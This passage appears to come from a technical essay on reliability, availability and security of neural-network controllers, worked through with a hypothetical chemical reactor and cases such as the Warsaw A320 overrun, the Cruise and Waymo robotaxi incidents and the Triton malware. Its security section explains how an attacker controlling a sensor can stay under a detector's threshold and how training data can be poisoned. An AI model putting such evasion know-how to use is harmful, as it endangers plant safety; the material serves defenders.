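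A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, whose majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, since models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Weaker models in the vote probably contributed, but a vote of 15 independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

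*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) defines limits on what any vote among networks that process camera images can achieve. The upper limit is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and the lower limit is the share that all of them get right. Suppose two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Any vote then gets between one third and two thirds of the objects right, because every rule finds the person and none can find the dog. A rule that accepts whatever either detector reports works like 1oo2 and finds the bicycle, but it also accepts every false detection. A rule that requires agreement works like 2oo2 and misses the bicycle.

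Giving redundant models different inputs may make their errors less correlated than giving them different architectures. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found highly correlated errors between two kinds of decision-tree model trained on the same data, and between two neural networks. It then trained eight models on housing data, each without one of the input variables, and found that models with similar inputs made similar errors. If the same holds for the reactor, a second network that also reads the temperature of the incoming water would be more useful than one with more layers. Giving two copies of the same network separate thermometers would help less. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment that reran a program on slightly changed versions of an input on which it had failed. The program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.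 A network that fails on every warm-water batch would be near the upper end of that range.

Some proposals for redundant AI do not account for this evidence. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) warns that identical models could all fail in the same way, and recommends an ensemble of networks with slightly different training data. But it treats the errors of such ensembles as independent.

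*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a useful measure, the share of the gain expected from independent failures that voting delivers. But a high share can mislead in safety work. In the example with hard batches, both networks fail on one batch in 10,000, instead of the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. By the same ratio, the pair delivers 90% of the expected gain, yet it fails 100 times as often as expected.

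### Voting on a valve position

Two controllers that set a valve can differ by any amount, unlike thermostats that only output yes or no. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 handled such differences for the panels that extend from the wing at low speed. Two programs ran on different processors, and if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for too long, the system disconnected. The aircraft could still land safely without it. In the reactor, a fallback controller could likewise take over from the network.

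The threshold for treating a disagreement as a fault is hard to choose for learned controllers because two of them can differ and both be right. For example, one may open a valve early and slightly, while the other opens it later and further. A tight threshold would flag this difference as a fault, but a loose one would miss real errors. With three controllers, the middle command is usually a good choice because a single extreme command is never the middle one. Averaging is riskier because if one network steers a car left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average command sends the car straight into it.

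Disagreement between networks is still a useful warning. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested kept a larger margin when its networks disagreed. But agreement is weak evidence of safety, because three networks trained only on water at 15 °C may all make the same error when the water is warmer.

### Checking a sensor against a model

ASTM's input manager can use a model of the plant to detect a faulty sensor. Engineers call this analytical redundancy because a calculation takes the place of a spare sensor. A monitor raises an alarm if the difference between the calculated and measured values, called the residual, is too large.

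In the reactor, heat flows from the vessel to the coolant in proportion to the difference between their temperatures. Suppose that 1 kW flows for each degree of difference and the coolant averages 30 °C. If the coolant carries away 119 kW, as calculated from its flow rate and temperature rise, the vessel must be at 30 + 119 = 149 °C. If the thermometer reads 141 °C, the residual is 8 °C, and a monitor with a threshold of 5 °C detects the fault. The threshold cannot be much lower, because a 3% error in the heat flow shifts the calculated temperature by about 3.6 °C.

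A model and a sensor can also fail from a common cause. Deposits that coat the thermometer may also coat the vessel wall and slow the flow of heat. If the heat flow falls by 7%, the coolant carries away about 111 kW, the calculation gives 141 °C, and the faulty reading passes the check. Engineers can train a network to make the prediction when they have no equation, but if it learns from the same simulated batches as the controller, it will probably be wrong in the same conditions.

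The monitor can detect a conflict from a single residual, but it can't tell which measurement is wrong. With two thermometer readings and the calculated value, it can identify the one that disagrees with the other two, much like a two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote.

### Carrying on after an actuator fails

Fault-tolerant control keeps a plant running safely after a part fails. A passive design, like robust control, uses one fixed controller that can cope with every fault on a list. An active design diagnoses the fault and then changes the commands.

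Suppose that the reactor has two coolant valves, and that each removes up to 2 °C a minute. If u₁ and u₂ are their openings between 0 and 1, the total cooling is

v = 2u₁ + 2u₂.

The controller normally opens both valves halfway to remove 2 °C a minute. If the first valve sticks at 20% open, that valve removes only 0.4 °C a minute, so the second has to open to 80%. If the reaction needs 3 °C a minute of cooling, the second valve would have to open to 130%, which is impossible, so the controller has to cut off the feed.

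This works best when the learned controller chooses only the total v and a fixed formula divides it between the valves. The network then needs no information about the stuck valve, as long as the valves can still produce the total. A network that sets both valves directly would need training with each valve stuck at various positions.

Feedback can hide such a fault. When the first valve sticks, the temperature begins to rise, and an ordinary controller opens the second valve further. The temperature returns to normal, and until a concentrated feed arrives, nobody notices that most of the spare cooling has gone. A monitor should therefore compare each valve's measured position with its command, as well as watching the temperature. Designers also have to add the time needed for diagnosis to the other delays when they set the margin.

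### Faults in the processor

A controller can also give a wrong command because a hardware fault has flipped a bit. Heat, voltage variations and ageing can all cause this, but *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) names cosmic rays as the main cause. The processor usually keeps running with no sign of an error. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In an 8-bit weight between −128 and 127, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 128. In a 32-bit floating-point number, a single flipped bit can turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

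Fault-injection studies change bits deliberately and record what happens. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) tested a neural-network processor for satellites by simulating 100,000 faults in each scenario. The outcomes fell into four groups: no effect, a fault that the processor detected and corrected, a wrong result, and a processor that hung until someone reset it. These studies measure how likely a fault is to cause harm once it has occurred. To get a failure rate, engineers multiply that probability by how often faults occur. If a bit changes once in 10,000 hours and 2% of changes give a wrong result, the processor produces one wrong result in 500,000 hours. The percentage depends on the calculation. In the *Safe-NEureka* tests, a type of network layer that kept more of the circuits busy produced more wrong results.

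*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) explains that exposing a chip to a particle beam is more realistic than simulation but shows little of how a fault spreads inside the chip, which a simulation can track. Many studies use reprogrammable chips as prototypes, and *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cautions that these chips' fault rates do not carry over directly to finished processors.

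Identical copies work well against random hardware faults. In lockstep, two processors run the same calculation simultaneously, and a comparator stops them if their results differ. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) did not test two identical networks because the test was expected to show only random hardware errors. The comparator cannot detect a dangerous command that the network learned in training, since both copies produce it. A 2oo2 comparison of different networks might detect it, but cannot require exactly equal outputs.

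Another protection is fault-aware training, in which developers flip random bits during training so that the network learns to tolerate such errors. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) applies this method to the arithmetic circuits, which occupy most of the chip, and assumes that hardware protects the circuits that control the order of the calculations. That assumption matters because fault injection has shown control registers to be especially vulnerable, according to *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection*.

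For the reactor, a changed bit is most dangerous in the memory that holds the weights. An error in a temporary result spoils one valve command, which the network corrects a second later, but an error in a stored weight affects every command until someone reloads the network. The designers can use memory that corrects single-bit errors and reload the weights from a verified copy before each batch.

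## When does protecting safety reduce availability?

Trips, comparators and runtime monitors protect the reactor by stopping it or by taking control away from the network. Sometimes they do so when nothing is wrong, and a stopped reactor makes no product. Availability measures the loss as the share of time in which the plant delivers its service:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime).

### The price of a false alarm

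Suppose the designers add a monitor that compares the plant's condition with the network's training data and stops the reactor if the two look too different. It checks once a minute. In normal conditions each check has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of raising a false alarm, so the reactor runs for 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours, between false alarms on average. If the operators then need four hours to look for a fault, clear the vessel and restart,

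availability = 167 / (167 + 4) = 97.7%.

The reactor stops unnecessarily about 51 times a year and stands idle for about 205 hours. Three thermostats with two-out-of-three voting would cause one such stop in 100 years. The monitor causes far more because it can raise a false alarm in any of the year's 525,600 minutes. Each stop also carries some risk, since the operators have to deal with a half-finished batch.

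In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters. Feed from a new supplier may look unfamiliar to the monitor all day, and the reactor will then trip again soon after every restart. The designers could require two alarms in a row before a stop. This would reduce the false-alarm probability to 10⁻⁸ if successive checks were independent, but with the new feed they are not. A second check also takes another minute, so the monitor is useful against slow causes of danger, such as warm water, but the thermostat still has to deal with a temperature that rises by 1 °C a second.

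### Where to set the threshold

A monitor of this kind computes a score for how unfamiliar the conditions are and raises an alarm above a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. For example, suppose that scores in normal conditions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores in dangerous conditions follow the same curve centred on 5:

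| Threshold | False alarms per check | Unnecessary stops a year | Availability | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 10⁻³ | 424 | 80.6% | 3% |
| 3.72 | 10⁻⁴ | 51 | 97.7% | 10% |
| 4.26 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 99.8% | 23% |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one gains about 184 hours of production a year, but whether the owner may take them depends on the safety limit. Suppose dangerous conditions arise once a year. If 10% are missed, the trip has to act once in 10 years, and a trip that fails on 5 in 1,000 demands, backed by the relief valve, just meets the earlier limit of one burst vessel in 200,000 years. If 23% are missed, the vessel bursts about once in 87,000 years. If the limit is fixed, the designers have to find the extra production elsewhere. For example, cutting the restart from four hours to one would raise availability to 99.4% without missing any more dangerous conditions.

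Such monitors can perform worse in a plant than their published results suggest. Studies of monitors for image classifiers commonly report the miss rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so the other 5% cause false alarms. At that rate the reactor would trip after 20 minutes on average and be available 7.7% of the time, and fewer than one batch in 20 would finish.

The false-alarm rate is easy to measure. Under the formula for tests without failures, 30,000 independent checks without a false alarm, or three weeks of normal running, would support a claim that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴, at 95% confidence. The miss rate is harder to measure because it requires examples of danger. Detecting 29 out of 29 would support a claim that the monitor misses at most 10%, but few plants have 29 dangerous episodes on record. Testers therefore have to invent them, and a monitor that detects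 them all may still miss a danger the testers didn't think of.

False alarms also affect the people who respond to them. At the middle threshold, if there is one real danger a year, only about one alarm in 58 is genuine. Operators who have restarted the reactor 50 times after false alarms may well stop looking for a cause or switch the monitor off.

### Plants that can stop and plants that cannot

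All this assumes that stopping is safe. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent. The reactor has a safe state, but reaching it takes more than switching everything off, because the material already in the vessel keeps reacting after the feed stops and the coolant must keep flowing. Designers often use a coolant valve that a spring opens when the power fails, and this reactor would also need a pump with its own power supply.

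An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational. They must keep working after a fault, usually because a second controller takes over. This makes a false alarm much more serious. If a monitor like the reactor's could disconnect the only flight controller, it would do so by mistake on about 6% of ten-hour flights. Safety and availability are largely the same for such a system, because loss of service is itself the hazard.

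Between stopping and carrying on as normal there are degraded modes, in which a system delivers less than its full service. The robotaxi company Cruise (2024) released a report that lists five for its cars:

| Degraded state | What the car can still do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Drive normally for the rest of its shift |
| 2 | Finish its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return to the depot |
| 3 | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
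| 4 | Slow down gradually on a secondary system while steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Stop quickly in its lane |

A car with a more serious fault stops sooner and has less choice about where. This is reasonable, because a car that can barely steer should not keep driving to find a parking space. But it means that the most serious faults leave cars in the most awkward places.

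The reactor could also use a degraded mode, in which the monitor hands the valve to a fixed formula for an hour instead of stopping the reactor. The designers could then choose the most sensitive threshold in the table, which misses only 3% of dangers. The reactor would spend about 6% of its time on the formula. If the formula makes 20% less product, the loss is about 1.1% of production, compared with 2.3% for the stops at the middle threshold. This works only if the formula can handle whatever made the conditions unfamiliar.

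### Nine seconds at Warsaw

Spoilers or reverse thrust can bring an aircraft down if they deploy in flight, so airliners have logic that holds them back until the aircraft is on the ground. That logic was at work when the Lufthansa A320 ran off the runway in 1993. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions:

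- the spoilers extended if both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots;
- the thrust reversers deployed only if both legs were compressed;
- the wheel brakes depended on how fast the wheels were turning, and not on the load.

Harper had believed that the wheel brakes also waited for weight on the wheels.

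The crew had banked the aircraft against a crosswind, and its right leg touched down 770 m along a 2,800 m runway covered with water. The left leg touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers were fully out about two seconds after the left leg touched, and the wheel brakes took hold about two seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

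Harper defended the logic both because of the risk of veering off the side of the runway and because an aircraft that has not begun to brake can still take off and try again. The inquiry agreed that a second attempt was justified and still feasible. The crew did not make one because, when the right landing gear touched down, they got the false impression that they had landed properly.

The inquiry named the crew's decisions as the cause. They had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because of reports of sudden wind changes. They landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, over the limit of 10, although a cockpit display showed the wind. This weakens Harper's view that wrong wind information from air traffic control was the principal cause. However, the inquiry also found that the tower's wind data were out of date, that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes,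 and that they had no way to override the logic. It recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override.

Waiting was safe only while the crew could still take off again, and each second used up about 84 m of runway. The inquiry calculated that the aircraft needed roughly 310 m more runway to stop. That is less than half the distance it covered in those nine seconds, so even weak braking then might have been enough. The logic required the same indication from both legs, much like two-out-of-two voting, which prevents false deployments but leads to missed ones. Harper was right that there was good reason to wait, but the logic did not account for a crew already committed to stopping. An override would have helped this crew, but it would also allow another crew to deploy the spoilers in the air by mistake.

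### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped, but less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again and drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. The car's software was designed to make an emergency stop or, if it rated a collision as less severe, pull over to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly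 placed her at the side of the car. It therefore treated the collision as a side impact and pulled over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from treating that position as a place to stop.

A much cruder check, which used no information about pedestrians, ended the manoeuvre. The left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, so the software registered a fault and entered a degraded state, which made the car stop at once. Exponent found no hardware failure that could have contributed to the accident, so this is another case in which a system caused harm although all its parts were working.

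Staying where it was would have been far safer than moving. Pulling over makes sense after a light scrape, because other cars may run into a stationary one. But a car needs an accurate picture of its surroundings to pull over safely, and an unexpected collision is good evidence that its picture is wrong. Stopping unnecessarily blocks a lane for some minutes, which is far less serious than moving unnecessarily and possibly killing someone under the car. According to Krisher (2023), Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that keeps them stationary in similar cases.

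### When a whole fleet stops

Cars that stop can also do harm if enough of them do so at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars that stayed stopped at the dark lights and of others that stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them.

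Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

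Such a backlog can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case, staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so a car gets its answer almost immediately. If an outage raises incoming requests to 60 a minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another five. The confirmation check was a safeguard for each car separately, but a power cut is a common cause that affects them all. Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages.

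Stopping at a dark signal is safe for a single car with someone ready to answer, but it may not be for a fleet in a crisis. In *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Axios puts the number of Waymo cars in the city at about 1,000 and points out that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block the emergency services after an earthquake or during a fire. The outage also affected mobile phone networks, so a design that depends on remote help may lose it when most cars need it. The 7,000 crossings are some reassurance about the driving itself, though the company does not say how many cars got stuck or for how long.

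Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This is like giving the reactor's monitor a looser threshold, but only during a power cut. It should keep traffic moving, but with fewer human checks in conditions that the cars seldom meet.

### People as the fallback

Waymo's remote staff had to take over when the automatic system could not decide, a job that designers often give to people. Whether a person can do it depends first on time. Exponent's literature review for Cruise puts the average response time of attentive drivers at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. These people were already driving. Someone who is only supervising must first notice the alarm and work out what is happening. If that takes 10 seconds, a car at 60 mph covers about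 270 m in that time.

An operator at the reactor might need 30 seconds to respond. The sensor adds one second and the valve another five, so if the temperature rises by 1 °C a second, the alarm has to sound at 114 °C, well below the reactor's normal operating temperature. If it rises by only 0.1 °C a second, an alarm at 146 °C is early enough. An operator can therefore be the fallback for a slow temperature drift but not for a thermal runaway.

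Skill is the other condition, and it fades without practice. At the middle threshold in the table, the operators shut down and restart the reactor about once a week. At the higher one they do so about five times a year, so some members of a team of eight will not do it at all that year. Better automation therefore leaves operators less prepared to take over, unless the owner arranges practice. The pilot at the controls at Warsaw had 1,440 hours on the A320, but the inquiry records that he was completing a check after 90 days without flying. The inquiry did not name the break as a cause, but it did fault the cooperation between the two captains and thought the unusual make-up of the crew was probably to blame.

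People may also have to take control for much longer than a few minutes. If the reactor's network turns out to be faulty, the engineers may need two weeks to retrain and test it. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, argues that AI security policy should make keeping essential services running through disruption a central aim. It cites a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security*.

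The figure is self-reported and not specific to learned controllers. "Fully" is also a strict condition, so many of the other 85% may be able to run part of their plant by hand. Still, a fallback that lasts two days covers little of a 14-day repair. If the reactor's network needed such a repair once a year, the plant would lose 12 days, which alone would reduce availability to 96.7%. Someone who shuts the plant down deliberately could cause the same loss.

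Regular practice reduces production only slightly by comparison. If each of eight operators runs one batch a month by hand, they run 96 of the reactor's approximately 8,760 batches a year. Even if those batches yield 20% less, the reactor loses only about 0.2% of its production.

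## How does security change the design?

The failures in the earlier calculations happen by chance, but people can also cause failures on purpose. Security, the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised action, needs its own analysis because an attacker can choose which parts to attack and when.

### Why the arithmetic of reliability fails

The reactor's estimated rate of one burst vessel in 200,000 years was calculated by multiplying the failure rates of the network, the trip and the relief valve, which is valid only if the three fail independently. An attacker who can disable the trip and then mislead the network makes both fail together, leaving only the relief valve. That valve fails once in 100 demands, so each attempt has a 1% chance of bursting the vessel, which equals the risk from 2,000 years of accidental failures.

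The relief valve still counts in the calculation because a spring operates it and it has no software for an attacker to reach. That is a good reason to keep at least one such protection in any plant.

Test results also lose their meaning when an attacker can choose the inputs. Pai's formula weights each input by how often it occurs. A pattern of readings that makes the network shut the valve might occur naturally once in a billion batches, so it adds almost nothing to the failure rate, but an attacker who controls the thermometer could produce it in every batch. The 263,000 simulated batches without a failure therefore support no claim about attacks. A proof that covers every input in a range holds whoever chooses the input, unless the attacker can break one of its assumptions, such as that the thermometer is accurate.

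The rate of attacks is hard to estimate for a fault tree because it depends on the attackers' motives and costs. When someone publishes a weakness in a controller, the rate can also rise overnight at every plant that uses that model. Hazard analysis works better for attacks, because the STPA table of unsafe valve commands is just as useful when an intruder gives the command.

### Where a learned control loop is exposed

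The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries wrote joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, its model or the software around it. For the reactor, the main points of exposure are:

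| Part | What unauthorised changes could do |
|---|---|
| Training data | The network learns a wrong response and keeps it after the attacker has left |
| Model file | Untested weights replace the tested ones |
| Sensors | The network responds correctly to a false temperature |
| Data network | Commands arrive late, altered or not at all |
| Update channel | One false update reaches every reactor of the same type |
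| Operator interface | The operators see a normal batch and do not step in |

A conventional controller shares most of these weaknesses, but an engineer can check its few constants against the design documents. Nobody can find a malicious change by reading a neural network's hundred thousand weights. If the change affects the network's output only under a rare condition, ordinary tests will probably miss it as well.

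Secrecy also matters more for an intelligent controller than for a conventional one. Temperatures and flow rates normally soon stop being useful to a spy, but CISA points out that a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer. A central store of training data can help someone plan a more targeted attack, and an attacker with a copy of the model can take their time studying its weaknesses. Some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work, so buying one may give attackers a new way into the plant.

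### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the main series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. A conduit is a permitted communication path between zones. In outline, the engineers:

1. list the equipment and its connections;
2. group the equipment into zones, according to the harm that an intruder could do there;
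3. identify every conduit and remove those that the plant does not need;
4. set a target security level for each zone and conduit;
5. choose protections that meet the target, and check them in the finished plant.

The security levels, numbered 1 to 4, describe the attacker. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, while level 4 covers deliberate attacks by people with sophisticated methods, large resources and specialist knowledge of control systems. These levels do not correspond to safety integrity levels (SILs), which do not take attackers into account. For example, a reliable SIL 3 trip has almost no security if anyone on the plant's network can reprogram it.

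The reactor might have an office zone for the training computers, a control zone for the network and the coolant valve, and a safety zone for the trip. Plant records leave the control zone through a data diode, a device whose hardware passes data in only one direction. New models enter by a separate, guarded conduit, and no equipment outside the safety zone can write to the trip. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) likewise recommends separating control from safety systems, sending data mostly outwards, and ensuring that each zone can run its critical functions without outside networks. The reactor's network should not run on a supplier's remote servers, because a lost connection would leave the valve without its controller.

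The quality of the equipment list from the first step limits how well the zones work. In September 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked devices of this kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*.

### Signed models and traceable data

A digital signature protects the model file on its way from testing to the plant. After engineers approve a network, a program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key that never enters the plant. Before loading the file, the controller recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one weight has changed, the check fails and the controller keeps the old network. An ordinary checksum would detect a bit flipped by a cosmic ray,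 but an attacker who changes the weights can also recompute the checksum. The attacker cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

The signature shows who approved the network, not whether the network is safe. If someone poisoned the training data by planting false examples in it, the engineers may sign a dangerous network in good faith. They need a record of each training batch's provenance: where it came from, when, who handled it, and its fingerprint. The record does not identify false data, but if the engineers later discover that someone manipulated a thermometer from March to May, it lets them remove the affected batches and retrain the network.

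CISA generally prioritizes signing over encryption for messages inside the plant. Encryption can delay time-sensitive commands, and communication may stop if its certificates expire. A signed message in plain text remains readable after its certificate expires.

### Comparing measurements with predictions

Signatures cannot help if the thermometer itself reports a false value. The heat-balance check described earlier can help detect the false value because it tests whether measurements contradict each other, which a monitor for unfamiliar inputs does not do.

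Let r be the list of residuals, and let Σ be their covariance matrix in normal operation. The usual test statistic is

g = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

and the detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold τ. For a single thermometer whose residual has standard deviation σ, this is simply g = (r/σ)².

Suppose σ is 1 °C, the residuals follow a bell curve, and the detector makes one independent check a minute. The network holds the reported temperature at 142 °C. An attacker who controls the reading and knows the threshold can keep the reported value slightly less than √τ degrees below the calculated one without ever causing an alarm.

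| Threshold τ | Residual that raises an alarm | False alarms | True temperature an attacker can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 °C | 1,400 a year | 145 °C |
| 16 | 4 °C | 33 a year | 146 °C |
| 25 | 5 °C | one in 3 years | 147 °C |
| 36 | 6 °C | one in 1,000 years | 148 °C |

If every alarm stops the reactor for four hours, the lowest threshold reduces availability to about 61%, while the next lowest allows 98.5%. With τ at 25, the detector hardly ever stops the reactor by mistake, but an attacker can use up five of the eight degrees of margin. A reactor at 147 °C may already be impossible to bring back under control if its temperature is rising quickly.

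A detector that adds up small discrepancies can do better against a lasting manipulation. The cumulative sum test computes

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

at each check k and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. With b at 2 °C and h at 5 °C, a constant offset of 4 °C causes an alarm in the third minute. The attacker can now hide only about 2 °C indefinitely. But the test also mistakes the 3.6 °C shift from a 3% error in the heat flow for an attack within four minutes. Unless the engineers can calibrate the meter more accurately, they have to raise b to about 4 °C, which gives the attacker those degrees back.

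The detector must also base its prediction on measurements that the attacker does not control. If it predicts each temperature from the last reported one, a false reading can drift by 0.2 °C a minute and be 8 °C too low after 40 minutes, even though the manipulation never adds more than 0.2 °C to the residual. An attacker who controls both the thermometer and the coolant measurements can make them agree perfectly. The trip's thermometer should therefore be in the safety zone, where the same intrusion cannot reach it.

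### Patches, passwords and emergencies

Security measures can interfere with safe operation. A software patch that closes a security hole may alter the timing or rounding that a safety proof depends on, so engineers have to repeat at least part of the verification. If each patch takes the reactor out of service for eight hours, including new tests of the trip, monthly patches add up to 96 hours of downtime a year, or 1.1% of the reactor's time. Patching once a year reduces the downtime to eight hours, but a weakness that becomes public at a random time then stays unpatched for six months on average.

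CISA discourages patches outside planned maintenance unless the danger is exceptional, and recommends isolating and monitoring vulnerable equipment in the meantime. In Infosecurity Magazine, Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens argues for containing intruders because many industrial devices cannot be patched quickly, while John Gallagher of Viakoo warns of backlogs without automated patching. Both men work for companies that sell what they recommend. For the reactor, a small filter on its own processor would ease the conflict, since engineers could patch the network's computer without changing the verified protection.

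Entering a password can delay an operator in an emergency. If the reactor's operator had to spend 20 seconds logging in during a rapid temperature rise, the alarm would have to sound at 94 °C instead of the earlier figure of 114 °C. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests emergency accounts that expire soon and leave a detailed record. A better arrangement for the reactor is a button in a locked control room that opens the coolant valve and stops the feed without a login. Resuming the feed or closing the valve would still require a login.

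Automatic responses to attacks need similar care. Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warned that cutting off a suspicious device might also cut off a military base's clean water, as MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports.

### Triton

Any function that can stop a plant also gives an attacker a way to stop it. With M-out-of-N voting, an attacker needs control of M channels to force a shutdown and N − M + 1 channels to prevent one. In 1oo2, that means one channel to force a shutdown and both to prevent it. In 2oo3, the attacker needs two channels for either. Voting offers little protection if all the channels accept programs from the same computer, because an attacker who controls that computer can control every channel.

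In August 2017, the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut part of the plant down. Investigators found that intruders had reached an engineering computer with access to the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. The intruders had installed malware, known as Triton or Trisis, that could change the controllers' programs. A physical key switch on the controllers should have prevented this, but someone had left it in the position that allows programming.

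A Triconex controller runs its program on three processors and compares them. According to FireEye, a security company that investigated, the program code on the redundant processors failed a comparison, so the controllers went to their safe state. FireEye thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage. People who worked on the response later described an earlier shutdown that June, which engineers had attributed to a mechanical fault.

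The fail-safe design worked well, since the intruders' mistake stopped production but killed no one. But the comparison was meant to catch random hardware faults. If the intruders had loaded the same working code into all three processors, it would have found no difference. They could then have left the plant running without its last automatic protection and waited for an accident, or caused one.

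Triton matters for learned controllers because many of the designs described earlier rely on a trip or filter to make up for an unproven network. An attacker who disables that protection removes the main argument for letting the network run. CISA says that if intruders have reached a safety system, shutting down the plant can limit the harm to a financial loss. A compromised engineering computer that is disconnected from the plant may not justify a shutdown. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so its designers must keep intruders out of the protective system or provide a second one that intruders cannot reach.

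### The threat and the guidance in 2026

Attacks on industrial controllers were in the news more often in 2026. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published in April, warns of attacks on the small industrial computers that run much automatic machinery. In July the FBI and its partners extended the warning to equipment from Schneider Electric and Siemens, and added advice on detecting malicious changes in reusable controller code. By October, attacks had affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that many of the devices should not have been on the internet and had default passwords or none.

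On 19 August, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies issued a further warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), about attackers who use AI to write attack programs and disguise them as monitoring tools. Their targets include safety controllers, and the chemical industry is among the sectors they target most. The agencies think the attackers are probably still exploring plants and preparing to disrupt them later. The agencies also say AI dramatically reduces the skill and time these attacks require, which is another reason not to treat the frequency of attacks as constant.

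The attackers in these warnings mostly exploit known weaknesses and careless configuration, and they target ordinary controllers rather than learned models. An owner with limited money should therefore disconnect exposed devices, change default passwords and install overdue patches before spending much on defences against poisoned data.

On 8 October the NSA published guidance on zero trust for defence systems. Zero trust means assuming an intruder may already be inside the network and continuously verifying users, devices and communications. Old equipment often cannot do this, and the announcement set no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision released in September, also adds zero-trust principles. A safety filter already applies the same idea to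 the learned controller by checking every command, even though the commands come from inside the plant. However, it usually accepts sensor readings without verifying them, and under zero trust it should verify those too.

The joint guidance of December 2025 deals with AI most directly. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of a plant without a person in the loop, and to provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Human oversight suits a planner that proposes the day's batches, but a person cannot approve a valve command every second. The agencies also recommend refining models continuously with new plant data, but warn that data may be poisoned, so an owner who follows this advice has to treat every retraining as a possible route for attack.

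### Does existing practice already cover AI?

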